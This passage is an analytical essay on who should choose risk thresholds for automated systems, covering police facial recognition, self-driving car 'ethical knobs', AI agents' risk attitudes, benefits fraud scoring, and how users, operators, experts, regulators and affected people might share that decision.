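Essex Police last deployed live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force had commissioned two studies, and the first suggested that the system was more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than others on it. The force paused deployments while it worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software. The second study found no statistically significant difference. In March 2026 the force said it had revised its procedures and was confident that it could resume deployments.

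Essex gave up all the benefit of the cameras for more than six months because of a possible bias. Outside criticism may also have influenced the decision. Big Brother Watch had obtained the force's impact assessment earlier in 2025, and experts had severely criticised the assessment, though Essex attributes the pause to the early test results. Unlike the bias in the national database, this one concerned how often the system recognised people whom police were looking for, so the pause does not show how Essex would respond to many wrong matches.

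The pause became public only when the ICO published an audit of the force in March 2026. Other operators may have made cautious or reckless choices that no auditor has come across. The ICO's audits are a better sample than newspaper investigations because they cover forces across England and Wales, including Leicestershire, which has never used live cameras. But they concentrate on data protection. A fair count of how operators use their freedom would need a dated record of every change to a cut-off, with the reason for it.

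## Should the individual user choose the setting?

The police and Meta kept their cut-offs secret, so the people at risk could neither accept nor reject them. A user who picks her own setting at least knows it exists. Benefit claimants have no such choice, but investors, drivers and people with AI assistants could choose their own settings.

Individual users have the strongest claim to choose the setting when they alone would bear any loss. Suppose two women of 60 each have £200,000 in savings. One also has a good pension and could lose half the money without changing how she lives, while the other will have little else to live on. A high-risk portfolio might suit the first woman but ruin the second. Even with identical finances, they might reasonably choose different settings if one worried about every fall in the market and the other did not.

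*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50 per cent chance of £300. This person is *risk-averse*, giving up £50 on average to avoid ending with nothing, and is not necessarily making a mistake. When reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, governments and companies have grounds for leaving the decision to each individual. But Thoma also points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully that person's to make, which is true of an investor's decisions about her own savings but not of a driver's decisions about a pedestrian's life.

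### An ethical knob for cars

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) nevertheless proposes giving passengers some of that power. The proposed control sets how a self-driving car acts when it cannot avoid putting somebody's life at risk. In "altruistic" mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in "egoistic" mode it does the opposite, and in "impartial" mode it counts every life equally.

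Real emergencies are uncertain, so they also describe a continuous version. The passenger picks a weight x between 0 and 1 for her own life, which leaves 1 − x for anyone else's. If swerving endangers her and driving on endangers a pedestrian, the car swerves when

x × chance that swerving kills her < (1 − x) × chance that driving on kills the pedestrian

With x at 0.6, she values her own life one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. If swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her and driving on has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) for swerving and 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9) for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of driving on would fall to 0.28 and the car would drive on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

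The legal case for the knob rests on the necessity defence. A driver who saves her own life at a stranger's expense can often plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance, and is in no danger, may not be able to. The knob would give both the decision and the responsibility to the person whose life is at stake. It might also persuade more people to use self-driving cars. Contissa and colleagues cite 2015 surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that would protect them. Most also disliked a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. If such a law kept people in human-driven cars, and those were more dangerous, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

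The difficulty is with selfish settings. A car set to value its passenger's life 99 times as much as a stranger's would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 2 per cent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that a plea of necessity would cover this. They want lawmakers to decide how selfish a setting may be, and they expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. A legal limit would be easy to interpret. If passengers could value their own lives at most twice as much as a stranger's, then a car choosing between one passenger and one pedestrian could never impose on the pedestrian more than twice the risk it spared the passenger.

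### Why everyone might choose badly

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that personal settings would leave drivers worse off even by their own standards. Suppose Ann and Bob meet in an emergency, and each is equally likely to be in the car that has to act. That car can swerve, with a 10 per cent chance of killing its own driver, or hold its course, with a 50 per cent chance of killing the other one. A considerate setting makes it swerve and a selfish one makes it hold its course. Their chances of dying are:

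| | Bob chooses considerate | Bob chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses considerate** | Ann 5%, Bob 5% | Ann 30%, Bob 0% |
| **Ann chooses selfish** | Ann 0%, Bob 30% | Ann 25%, Bob 25% |

Ann cuts her own risk of dying by five percentage points if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever Bob does, and Bob has the same incentive. If both choose it, each has a 25 per cent chance of dying, compared with 5 per cent if neither does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

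Gogoll and Müller's *Autonomous cars* gives an example with three people and two cars, according to Pan's (2022) student presentation of the article. Selfish settings cause 1.5 expected deaths and a mandatory setting causes one. Those figures make sense if two people share a car and either car is equally likely to have to act. Selfish cars then kill one person half the time and two people the other half, while cars that minimise deaths always sacrifice the person travelling alone. Someone who did not know where she would be sitting would have a one in two chance of dying with selfish settings and a one in three chance with the mandatory setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

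The argument is sound if drivers care only about themselves, but a milder preference need not cause the trap. In the example, Ann's car would hold its course only if she valued her own life more than five times as much as Bob's. A knob that let her value it at most twice as much would prevent the bad outcome and still leave her some choice. It would not prevent every such outcome, because a smaller preference is enough to make the car hold its course when the two risks are closer together, but the extra harm is also smaller in those cases.

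The argument also works only if Ann and Bob endanger each other. A pedestrian has no car and no knob, so a driver who never walks gets nothing in return for sparing pedestrians. The case for restraining that driver rests on the pedestrian's right not to have a stranger decide what her life is worth. That case would hold even if selfish settings were in every driver's interest.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, since nobody can presume that they would agree to it. He argues that a mandatory setting also sacrifices people without their consent, and takes a grave moral decision away from individuals. He compares it to a lottery that kills healthy people for their organs, which might save lives but would also spread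 fear. He therefore wants cars to have no rules for choosing one life over another. But such a car must still do something in an emergency, and if it always brakes in a straight line, the risk falls on whoever is in front of it. His proposal would stop a carmaker from ranking people by age or number, but the car's design would still affect who gets hurt.

### Driving styles on the road today

Drivers already make a more ordinary version of this choice. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, lets drivers choose a driving style. By October 2025 the options ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others.

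The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has so far focused mainly on what the software does on the road. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove a function that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had broken traffic laws. Later that month it asked Tesla for information about "Mad Max" and said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying the law.

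Traffic law thus limits the driver's choice much as a legal maximum would limit the ethical knob. Holding the driver responsible is a weaker safeguard, because she can weigh the danger to others only if she knows how much each driving style adds to it. She can't learn a style's crash rate from a name like "Mad Max".

### Whose proxy is the system?

Thoma gives a different reason for doubting that users should choose, which applies even if nobody is selfish. She calls it the *moral proxy problem*, and her argument has five steps:

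1. A system that cannot bear moral responsibility itself acts on behalf of some human, as that person's moral proxy.
2. That person could be an individual user, or somebody who controls many copies of the system at once, such as a designer or a regulator.
3. Someone who faces a risky choice once may reasonably prefer a safer option with a worse average result.
4. Someone who decides the same choice for a great many independent cases can be almost certain that the option with the better average will do better in total, so it would be unreasonable to prefer the safer one.
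5. The right setting therefore depends on whose proxy the system is.

Thoma's main example is a computerised rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. She thinks this choice would also be reasonable if the chance of saving three people were 34 per cent, although choosing Accident 2 would still save slightly more people on average.

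Now suppose that a designer decides how the software will handle every such choice, and that the outcomes are independent of one another. At odds of 50 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Number of rescues | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Saved on average by always choosing Accident 2 | Chance that Accident 2 saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
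| 30 | 30 | 45 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

A coordinator who faces the choice once has an even chance of regretting the gamble, but a designer responsible for a hundred rescues has almost no chance of regretting it. Thoma finds the same pattern in a driving example. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such incidents, staying would kill 300 people on average. Changing lanes would kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250.

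Engineers usually design a system to get the highest average score on its goals. Thoma observes that this takes the designer's side, generally without discussion. She does not say that they are wrong, because either choice has drawbacks. Cars that copied their owners' caution would almost certainly kill more people in total. If cars instead aimed for the best average outcome, companies or governments would control choices that individuals used to make, and owners would have to live with decisions they would have rejected. She also does not think that designers and users can simply share the responsibility. It seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths if the cars were only copying their owners, or to blame owners for gambles they would never have taken.

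### When repetition does not remove the risk

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and whether that step holds depends on the numbers. With a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, the gamble saves 1.02 on average, compared with one for the certain option. Over a hundred rescues, it would still have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the certain option. That chance would fall to 1 per cent only after about 27,000 rescues. A car company might face that many similar choices, but a rescue service probably would not.

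Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is a strong assumption about copies of the same software. Suppose every rescue centre relies on one digital map, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the map is faulty and no team can reach Accident 2. If the map is sound, each attempt has a five in nine chance of success, so the overall chance is still 50 per cent and a hundred rescues still save 150 people on average. But however many rescues use the map, there is now at least a 10 per cent chance that the gamble does worse than the certain option, because it saves nobody when the map is faulty. This risk, which tail-loss measures capture, gives a designer a good reason for caution.

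A good total can also hide who bears the losses. If a thousand investors each take the 50 per cent chance of £300 over the certain £100, together they will make about £150,000 instead of £100,000, but about 500 of them will get nothing. If the provider could pool the winnings and pay everybody £150, they would all be better off. Without pooling, the losers don't benefit from the higher average. An investment provider therefore cannot use its large number of customers to justify a bolder setting for a cautious saver, especially as a market crash would hit most of them at once.

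Rescue differs because the people at risk might favour the gamble themselves. In Thoma's example, someone who knew only that she would be one of the four victims would have a 25 per cent chance of survival if the team always went to Accident 1, but a 37.5 per cent chance if it always went to Accident 2. The coordinator's caution spares the coordinator the experience of saving nobody, but it lowers the victims' average chance of survival. Contissa and colleagues use similar reasoning against a rule that protects whoever faces the greatest individual risk. Under such a rule, a car would spare one pedestrian with a 90 per cent chance of dying by giving three passers-by a 60 per cent chance of dying each. A person equally likely to be any of the four would then have a 45 per cent chance of dying instead of 22.5 per cent.

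That reasoning fails if people know where they will be. If accidents in remote villages usually involve one person and accidents in towns usually involve three, a centre that always picks the option with the better average outcome will abandon the villager whenever it must choose between the two accidents. Thoma sets aside the fair distribution of risk to isolate the question of risk aversion, but a designer who acts on her fourth step has to take fairness into account.

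These cases support a narrower conclusion than the fourth step suggests. Designers have good reason to choose the option with the best average outcome when there are many largely independent choices, and when the same people share the gains and losses or could easily have been in each other's place. Many routine driving decisions may come close to meeting these conditions, but retirement savings do not.

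### AI agents that act for one person

An AI agent that books travel, negotiates prices or moves money takes risks that its user never sees. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán ask whose attitude to risk such an agent should follow. They suggest that an agent that stands in for its user should try to learn and copy the user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool can come with a fixed attitude, so that users pick a product that suits them. They also warn that an agent matched to a reckless user could endanger other people, and that nobody may be clearly responsible for the harm it does.

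Copying a user's attitude to risk is hard because someone who describes herself as cautious about money may still drive fast. Somebody also has to check that the agent follows the attitude it has been given. Dixon's replay of market data was a check of this kind, but the setting there was a number in a formula. A user who tells a language model to "be careful with my money" has no formula to inspect. She could instead offer it a series of choices between a certain sum and a gamble with known odds, and see where it switches from one to the other. If she would take a certain £80, but not a certain £70, over a 50 per cent chance of £300, the agent should switch between those two amounts.

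### How well people set a threshold

Giving users the choice also assumes that they can turn their preferences into a setting. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 72 engineering students ran a simulated factory inspection. A warning system showed red for products it classed as faulty and green for the rest, and the students decided whether to make or reject each one. They chose how much evidence of a fault the system needed before it showed red, and could change this threshold after every ten products.

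The students scored nothing for correct decisions. In some batches they lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. Either 15 or 85 per cent of the products were faulty. The students knew all these figures and could earn up to about $7. One group could also see how often a red or green signal would be right at each threshold (*predictive values*). Another saw what share of faulty and intact products the system would classify correctly (*diagnostic values*), and a third saw neither.

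The table compares the best thresholds with the average thresholds the students chose. A higher number means the system needs stronger evidence before it shows red.

| Share of products faulty | Costlier error | Best threshold | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Missed fault | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
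| 85% | Missed fault | −2.6 | −1.88 | −0.77 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.73 | −0.04 |

Students who saw predictive values responded well to the number of faulty products but hardly at all to the costs, which are the part of the task that expresses a risk appetite. When the costs of the two errors were swapped, the best threshold moved by about 1.7, but theirs moved by 0.2 or less. The relative cost of the errors changed by a factor of nearly six, but students across all three groups adjusted their thresholds as if it had changed by a factor of about 1.6.

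The group with predictive values lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 9.9 for the group with diagnostic values and 11.8 for the group with neither. With the best thresholds, the warning system could tell faulty products from intact ones well enough to limit the loss to about five points. Part of the extra loss arose because students sometimes overrode the warnings, though they followed at least 90 per cent of them. A second experiment with 57 students produced the same ranking of the three groups.

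The students seem to have gone wrong because they could not accept that a good setting might produce many wrong signals. Many said that they looked for a threshold that would make one kind of answer about 95 per cent reliable and the other about 85 per cent. In the benefits case, where fraud is rare, an official who likewise insisted that at least 80 per cent of suspensions be correct would catch about 20 of the 200 frauds, compared with 116 at a trade-off ratio of ten.

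These were students playing for small sums, and other people might do better with a system they use every day. Botzer and colleagues also describe a 1998 study in which people who adjusted their own warning threshold did almost as well as those with an automatic one, although they moved it in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. Botzer and colleagues advise calculating thresholds from a formula and setting them automatically wherever possible.

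That advice need not take the choice away from the user. The formula requires an estimate of how bad each error is, and when the loss is the user's own, she is usually the best person to give it. The software could ask her how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed fault and calculate the threshold from her answer. Before she confirms it, the software could show her how many errors of each kind to expect.

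## Should the operator, experts, regulators or the affected public choose?

An investor can choose the setting for her own savings because she bears the losses. At the benefits agency, the losses fall on different people, since a wrongful suspension harms one household and a missed fraud harms taxpayers and other claimants. Somebody has to choose a trade-off ratio on behalf of them all. The agency, experts on the system's errors, regulators or legislators, and the people affected each have a reasonable claim to make that choice.

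### The operator

The first argument for letting the agency choose is that a good setting depends on details that change from month to month, such as how quickly investigators can restore a payment, and the agency learns of these changes first. The second is that whoever answers for a system's results should also control it, and ministers will blame the agency if things go wrong.

A careful operator can choose well. As a risk manager at Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, Rob Quail developed a method that Anette Mikes, a professor of accounting, describes in Board Agenda. The board and executives rated how willing they were to put each objective at risk for the sake of another, from 1 (non-negotiable) to 5 (negotiable). Quail then used surveys and conversations with staff to find out which objectives took priority in practice. In Mikes's example, the company had declared that it would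 spend whatever was needed to retrain, reassign or retire meter readers replaced by smart meters, but managers were reluctant to spend the money. The benefits agency could similarly compare its official ratio with the one its decisions imply.

The first premise fails if an operator doesn't examine its own errors. Rotterdam's city government told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

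The more serious objection is that an operator may gain from harm that other people bear. Suppose a missed fraud costs the agency £3,000 and a wrongful suspension does £300 of harm, of which the agency bears £20 in staff time and the claimant bears the rest. When all the harm is counted, a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension. An agency that counts only its own losses will treat it as 150 times as bad and, if it has enough staff, suspend a third of its honest claimants.

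Lawmakers could make the agency pay for the other £280. The effect depends on how many of the people it harms actually receive the money:

| Wrongly suspended claimants who receive £280 | Agency's average cost per wrongful suspension | Ratio that suits the agency | Honest claimants suspended | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20 | 150 | 3,230 | 188 |
| One in five | £76 | 39 | 1,310 | 163 |
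| All | £300 | 10 | 356 | 116 |

If only one claimant in five sued, courts could restore the ratio of ten by awarding each one who sued five times her loss. Automatic payments would be fairer, because a claimant who doesn't know that a program flagged her cannot sue. Liability has less effect on a public agency, because its officials pay damages with public money.

Liability must also cover harm that spreads beyond the operator's own customers. Nagaraj and Lee model financial firms whose AI agents are connected, so that an attack on one can reach the others. In their model, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further harm can spread. The result is theoretical, but it gives regulators a reason to set minimum safeguards even where every firm compensates its own customers.

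### Experts and inductive risk

Unlike most people, statisticians and engineers understand how a cut-off, a base rate and a badly calibrated model combine to produce errors. In one experiment, even engineering students hardly responded to the costs of false alarms and missed warnings when they set warning thresholds. If bad settings come from misunderstanding, the people who understand the errors should choose the settings.

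Philosophers have an objection to this known as the *argument from inductive risk*. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give its classic form, from a 1953 article by Richard Rudner:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. The evidence for a hypothesis is always uncertain to some degree.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore judge that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable.
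4. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is often a moral question.
5. Scientists therefore make moral judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argues that a scientist needs much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In the same way, an engineer who reports that a claim "is fraudulent" has decided how much doubt is acceptable before the agency stops someone's rent money. Knowing how often the program is wrong gives her no special authority to make that decision.

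Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but should report the probabilities and leave the decision to others. On this view, the agency's engineers would report that a claim has a 12 per cent chance of fraud, and somebody else would decide whether to suspend it. This division suits the agency well, since a 12 per cent chance might justify a phone call but not a suspension, and the engineers may not know which the agency is considering.

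Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept, on uncertain evidence, that the estimate is right. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that value judgements enter even earlier, when scientists label individual cases (as a malignant tumour or not, for example) and choose the assumptions behind a statistical model.

According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the official Dutch algorithm register, the city's Smart Check program screened welfare applications by labelling each one "research-worthy" or not. It was trained on historical data about which applications had required further investigation. That data partly reflected somebody's view of how much suspicion justifies an inquiry. Even officials who received only a probability from such a program would unknowingly rely on that view.

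The choice of training objective also matters, and it isn't neutral. Suppose one claimant has a 30 per cent chance of a £200 fraud and another has a 5 per cent chance of a £5,000 fraud. A program trained to find as many frauds as possible would rank the first claimant higher. A program trained to save money would rank the second higher, because the expected loss is £250 for the second claimant and £60 for the first.

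Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can avoid such judgements if they qualify their claims thoroughly enough. The agency's engineers could usefully report how the scores change under a narrow and a broad definition of fraud. But they couldn't do this for every choice they made, so they would still have to judge which choices matter enough to report.

The argument from inductive risk therefore refutes the claim that experts should choose alone, but experts are still needed. Kaivanto and Steel point out that philosophers writing about inductive risk have paid very little attention to base rates, without which nobody can place a cut-off sensibly. A committee with good values but no statistician might think it harmless to suspend 5 per cent of honest claimants, which in the agency's case is 490 people. Experts should list the value judgements inside the model, show what would happen under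 the alternatives, and let somebody else choose among them.

### Regulators and legislatures

The argument for public authority starts from the fact that claimants cannot opt out. Whoever makes a decision that harms people who have no choice should answer to all of them and apply the same rules to everyone. Elected legislators, and regulators acting under their instructions, come closest to doing this.

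*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that regulators should set the acceptable level of risk for the most advanced AI, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Until regulators set such limits for AI, the framework recommends that developers state their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

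The case for regulators is stronger when decisions affect people's rights. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that the state has the primary duty to protect fundamental rights. They note that an automated system applies the same rules to everyone it covers, so a small error can affect a large part of the population, and that people often struggle to detect or prove the harm afterwards. These are reasons to set rules in advance. Orwat and colleagues consider the level of acceptable risk one of the most critical value judgements in regulation. They found that the proposed EU AI Act divided such judgements among different bodies, and called for scientific and political debate so that the judgements would not lack democratic legitimacy.

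Partnership on AI's *Requirement 7* applies similar reasoning to programs that predict reoffending. The partnership, a coalition of companies, academics and campaign groups, argues that the thresholds for "low", "medium" and "high" risk are policy choices because they determine how many people courts detain. It says such questions "cannot and should not be answered by toolmakers alone", and cites a Californian law that would have created a panel to set the thresholds. Voters rejected that law in a 2020 referendum.

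A mandate does not guarantee good decisions, as US officials showed when they quietly tightened the prison risk threshold during the pandemic. A more general difficulty is that one number fits varied uses badly. Suppose two agencies have the same model and 10,000 claims each, but 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent at the first and 10 per cent at the second. A regulator could give both agencies the same harm limit or the same trade-off ratio:

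| National rule | Result where 2% of claims are fraudulent | Result where 10% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend at most 2% of honest claimants | Implied ratio of about 6 | Implied ratio of about 1 |
| Use a ratio of ten | 3.6% of honest claimants suspended | 17.2% of honest claimants suspended |

"The same rules for everyone" could mean either of these rules. The first rule protects every honest claimant equally, but makes the second agency miss more than half of its fraud. The second rule treats missed fraud alike everywhere, but leaves an honest claimant at the second agency nearly five times as likely to lose her payment.

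Aviation avoids this problem because its limit covers one kind of disaster, which hardly anyone would accept in exchange for some other benefit. That limit can also stay fixed for decades, whereas the fraud rate may halve in a year. Orwat and colleagues raise the related difficulty that existing law often relies on judges to interpret rules in context after the event. Such rules are hard to turn into general standards that developers can apply beforehand. These objections apply to a legislature that picks each agency's cut-off, but much less to one that sets a maximum level of harm and lets agencies choose within it.

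### The people affected

Sven Ove Hansson, who helped develop the model of three roles in risk decisions, argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people. In his view, others may override a person's right if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic could meet this condition where everybody endangers others a little and also gets to travel.

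The condition concerns the practice rather than who designs it, so it does not by itself give claimants a vote. The case for a vote rests mostly on two further premises. The first is that the people exposed know best what a missed payment does to a household and which safeguards would help. The second is that those who profit from the exposure are poor judges of its fairness.

The earlier figures can show whether the agency meets the condition. At a ratio of ten, it stops 116 frauds and saves £348,000, or about £36 for each honest claimant. Wrongful suspensions cost the average honest claimant £10. If the savings went into higher benefits or faster reviews, she would gain from the system. If the Treasury kept the money, she would bear the risk of wrongful suspension and get little in return beyond helping to keep the benefit solvent.

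A system can be unfair even if claimants gain on average. If the agency applied the same cut-off in both regions, an honest claimant would expect to lose about £16 in the north and about £4 in the south, so paying everyone £10 would leave northerners worse off. An average gain would also not compensate a family that lost its home. Whether a system meets Hansson's condition therefore depends on compensation, the speed of reviews and the spread of errors, as well as the cut-off.

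### Participation in practice

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a service design its algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. The algorithm had to balance a fair spread of donations against efficiency, which included how far volunteers drove.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a computer model of how they thought the charity should allocate food. When a donation arrived, each model ranked the possible recipients. The system treated these rankings as votes and combined them using the *Borda rule*, which gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it and picks the option with the most points. It then gave its recommendation, with an explanation, to the staff who made the decision.

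Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the resulting algorithm and considered it fair. In a test on historical data, the algorithm spread donations more equitably than human dispatchers without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in managers' decisions.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can express a trade-off precisely enough for a computer to use. It is weaker evidence for the benefits agency, because the test used past donations and allocating food poorly does less harm than falsely suspecting someone of fraud. Lee and colleagues also found that the way they asked people to build their models may have influenced the beliefs recorded in them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the Borda rule in AI systems that many people build together, but the researchers ran their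 own systems centrally and did not test the rule. They mention that such systems could also weight votes by how much each person had contributed. In the benefits case, that might give a software supplier a large vote and a claimant none.

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check is less encouraging. The city began the program in 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a citizen council on work and income gave valuable input on its design and use. The city revised the program after tests revealed bias, then piloted it on real applications from April to July 2023. The program used 15 pieces of data about each application, and an employee checked every result. The account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the program.

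Consultation could not make up for a program that treated people unfairly. But Amsterdam tested for bias, measured the results in use and stopped the program. Rotterdam and CNAF could not have stopped theirs on the same grounds without testing. Amsterdam also gave reporters the code and documents as soon as they asked, according to Lighthouse Reports, so outsiders could examine the failure.

Opinion surveys cover many more people in much less depth. The ICO commissioned Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, which combined focus groups with a survey of 3,216 people across the UK in February 2025. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent were comfortable with police use of face recognition, and 91 per cent wanted every force to follow the same rules. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* also found majority support in England and Wales, along with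 concern about false identification.

The police cannot derive a cut-off from either result. Revealing Reality asked people how comfortable they were, not how many wrong matches they would accept for each suspect found. Fifty-three per cent put accuracy among their top three priorities for regulation, but accuracy does not determine how to divide the remaining errors between wrong matches and missed suspects.

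Answers also depended on the question. Seventy per cent agreed that police should say when and where they use live cameras, but 61 per cent chose effectiveness over openness when they had to pick one. Some focus-group participants changed their views as they discussed how suspects might avoid the cameras. A group that has time to consider such consequences may therefore give better guidance than a poll.

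### Who speaks, and what if they disagree?

A majority can hide the views of the people most at risk. In Revealing Reality's survey, 40 per cent of Black women were comfortable with police use of face recognition, compared with 70 per cent of Black men and 64 per cent of white women. Only about 111 respondents were Black after weighting, but the difference between Black women and Black men was statistically significant. In laboratory tests, the police database software returned wrong faces most often for Black women. National support of 63 per cent is therefore weak evidence of whether the people who bear most of the errors accept them.

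The agency would meet the same problem if it chose a panel by lottery. If one adult in 50 received the benefit, a panel of 15 would have about a three in four chance of containing no claimants. To guarantee that claimants were included, the agency would have to reserve seats for them, and the number of seats would influence the ratio the panel chose.

Organisations can speak for people who lack the time or confidence to attend. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's public register of algorithms, used ombudsmen and civil-society groups in this way because they understand how public services affect citizens. The participants learned about the register and one of its systems in three stages before the main exercise. Such groups bring knowledge that a random panel lacks, but they mainly meet people who have complained. They may hear from few claimants who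 never found out why the agency suspended them, and from almost nobody who benefits when it stops a fraud.

Even a representative panel may disagree, and the voting rule can then decide the result. Suppose a panel of 15 ranks ratios of 5, 10 and 20. Eight members prefer 10, then 20, then 5, while seven prefer 20, then 10, then 5. Under the Borda rule, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, so 10 beats 20 by 23 points to 22. An official then adds 40 as an option, which the eight rank last and the seven rank second. The top three places now earn three, two and one points, so 20 beats 10 by 37 points to 31, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

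The panel could avoid this by having each member name a ratio and taking the median. Here the median is ten with either menu, and a member who wants 20 cannot move it by asking for 100. But if nine members have no experience of living on benefits and all want a ratio of 40, the median will be 40 whatever the other six choose. Claimants therefore need some protections that do not depend on the vote, because most of the panel will never suffer the harm they face.

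### Dividing the authority

No single group has both the knowledge and the standing to choose alone, so each should probably have the part of the decision that suits it. The law would set the outer limits, a body that includes affected people would set a range within them, and the operator would choose a setting from that range. At each stage, experts would explain the likely errors. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues for public participation in AI, suggests a similar mix of common guidelines and local freedom to extend participation to whole countries.

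For the benefits agency, Parliament might rule that no agency may wrongly suspend more than 4 per cent of honest claimants a year. It might also require payment to restart after 14 days if no investigator has reached a decision. Engineers would then explain the effects of each ratio to a panel of claimants and other taxpayers, which might settle on a range from five to ten. Within that range, the agency might choose eight because of its staffing. At that ratio, it could expect to suspend 277 honest claimants and catch 107 frauds.

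The rules for changing the setting matter as much as the first choice, because an operator that can alter it quietly is not bound by the range. The agency could use rules such as these:

| Change | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| A different ratio within the range | The agency | It publishes the date, the reason and the expected errors before and after |
| A new base rate | The agency adjusts the cut-off to keep its ratio | It tells the panel, which reviews the range if the harm has changed |
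| A new model, label or training objective | The agency, after an independent test | The panel sees the new errors and confirms or changes the range |
| An emergency setting outside the range but within the law | The agency, for 14 days | The old setting returns unless the panel agrees to an extension |
| A new outer limit | Parliament | Every agency checks its setting again |

If the share of fraudulent claims halved and the agency kept its score cut-off, its ratio would rise from 8 to about 16, outside the panel's range. Raising the cut-off to restore the ratio would reduce wrongful suspensions from 280 to 119 and frauds caught from 54 to 40. The published record would show both reductions, so ministers could not describe the change as merely being more lenient on fraud.

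The agency should report wrongful suspensions to the panel as often as it reports missed savings. If similar rules had applied to the police photograph database, chiefs could still have reversed the higher cut-off, but they would have had to publish their reason and the number of wrong matches they expected.

Outsiders also need access to the records. *Facial recognition in policing*, published by the UK regulator, the ICO, in August 2026, reports on its audits of five police forces. The ICO found gaps in senior oversight, record-keeping and checks on accuracy, and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The forces had agreed to the audits, but a benefits agency with something to hide might refuse, so the panel would need a legal right to see its data.

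### Where the arrangement could fail

The panel may have no real influence. *The Right to AI* warns of "participation fatigue" when organisers keep consulting people and nothing changes. Claimants who give up days to attend would have good reason to stop if the agency had already chosen its setting or appointed only members who would agree with it. An independent body should select the members, and the agency should pay them for their time. The range must also bind the agency, which could otherwise consult the panel and ignore its answer.

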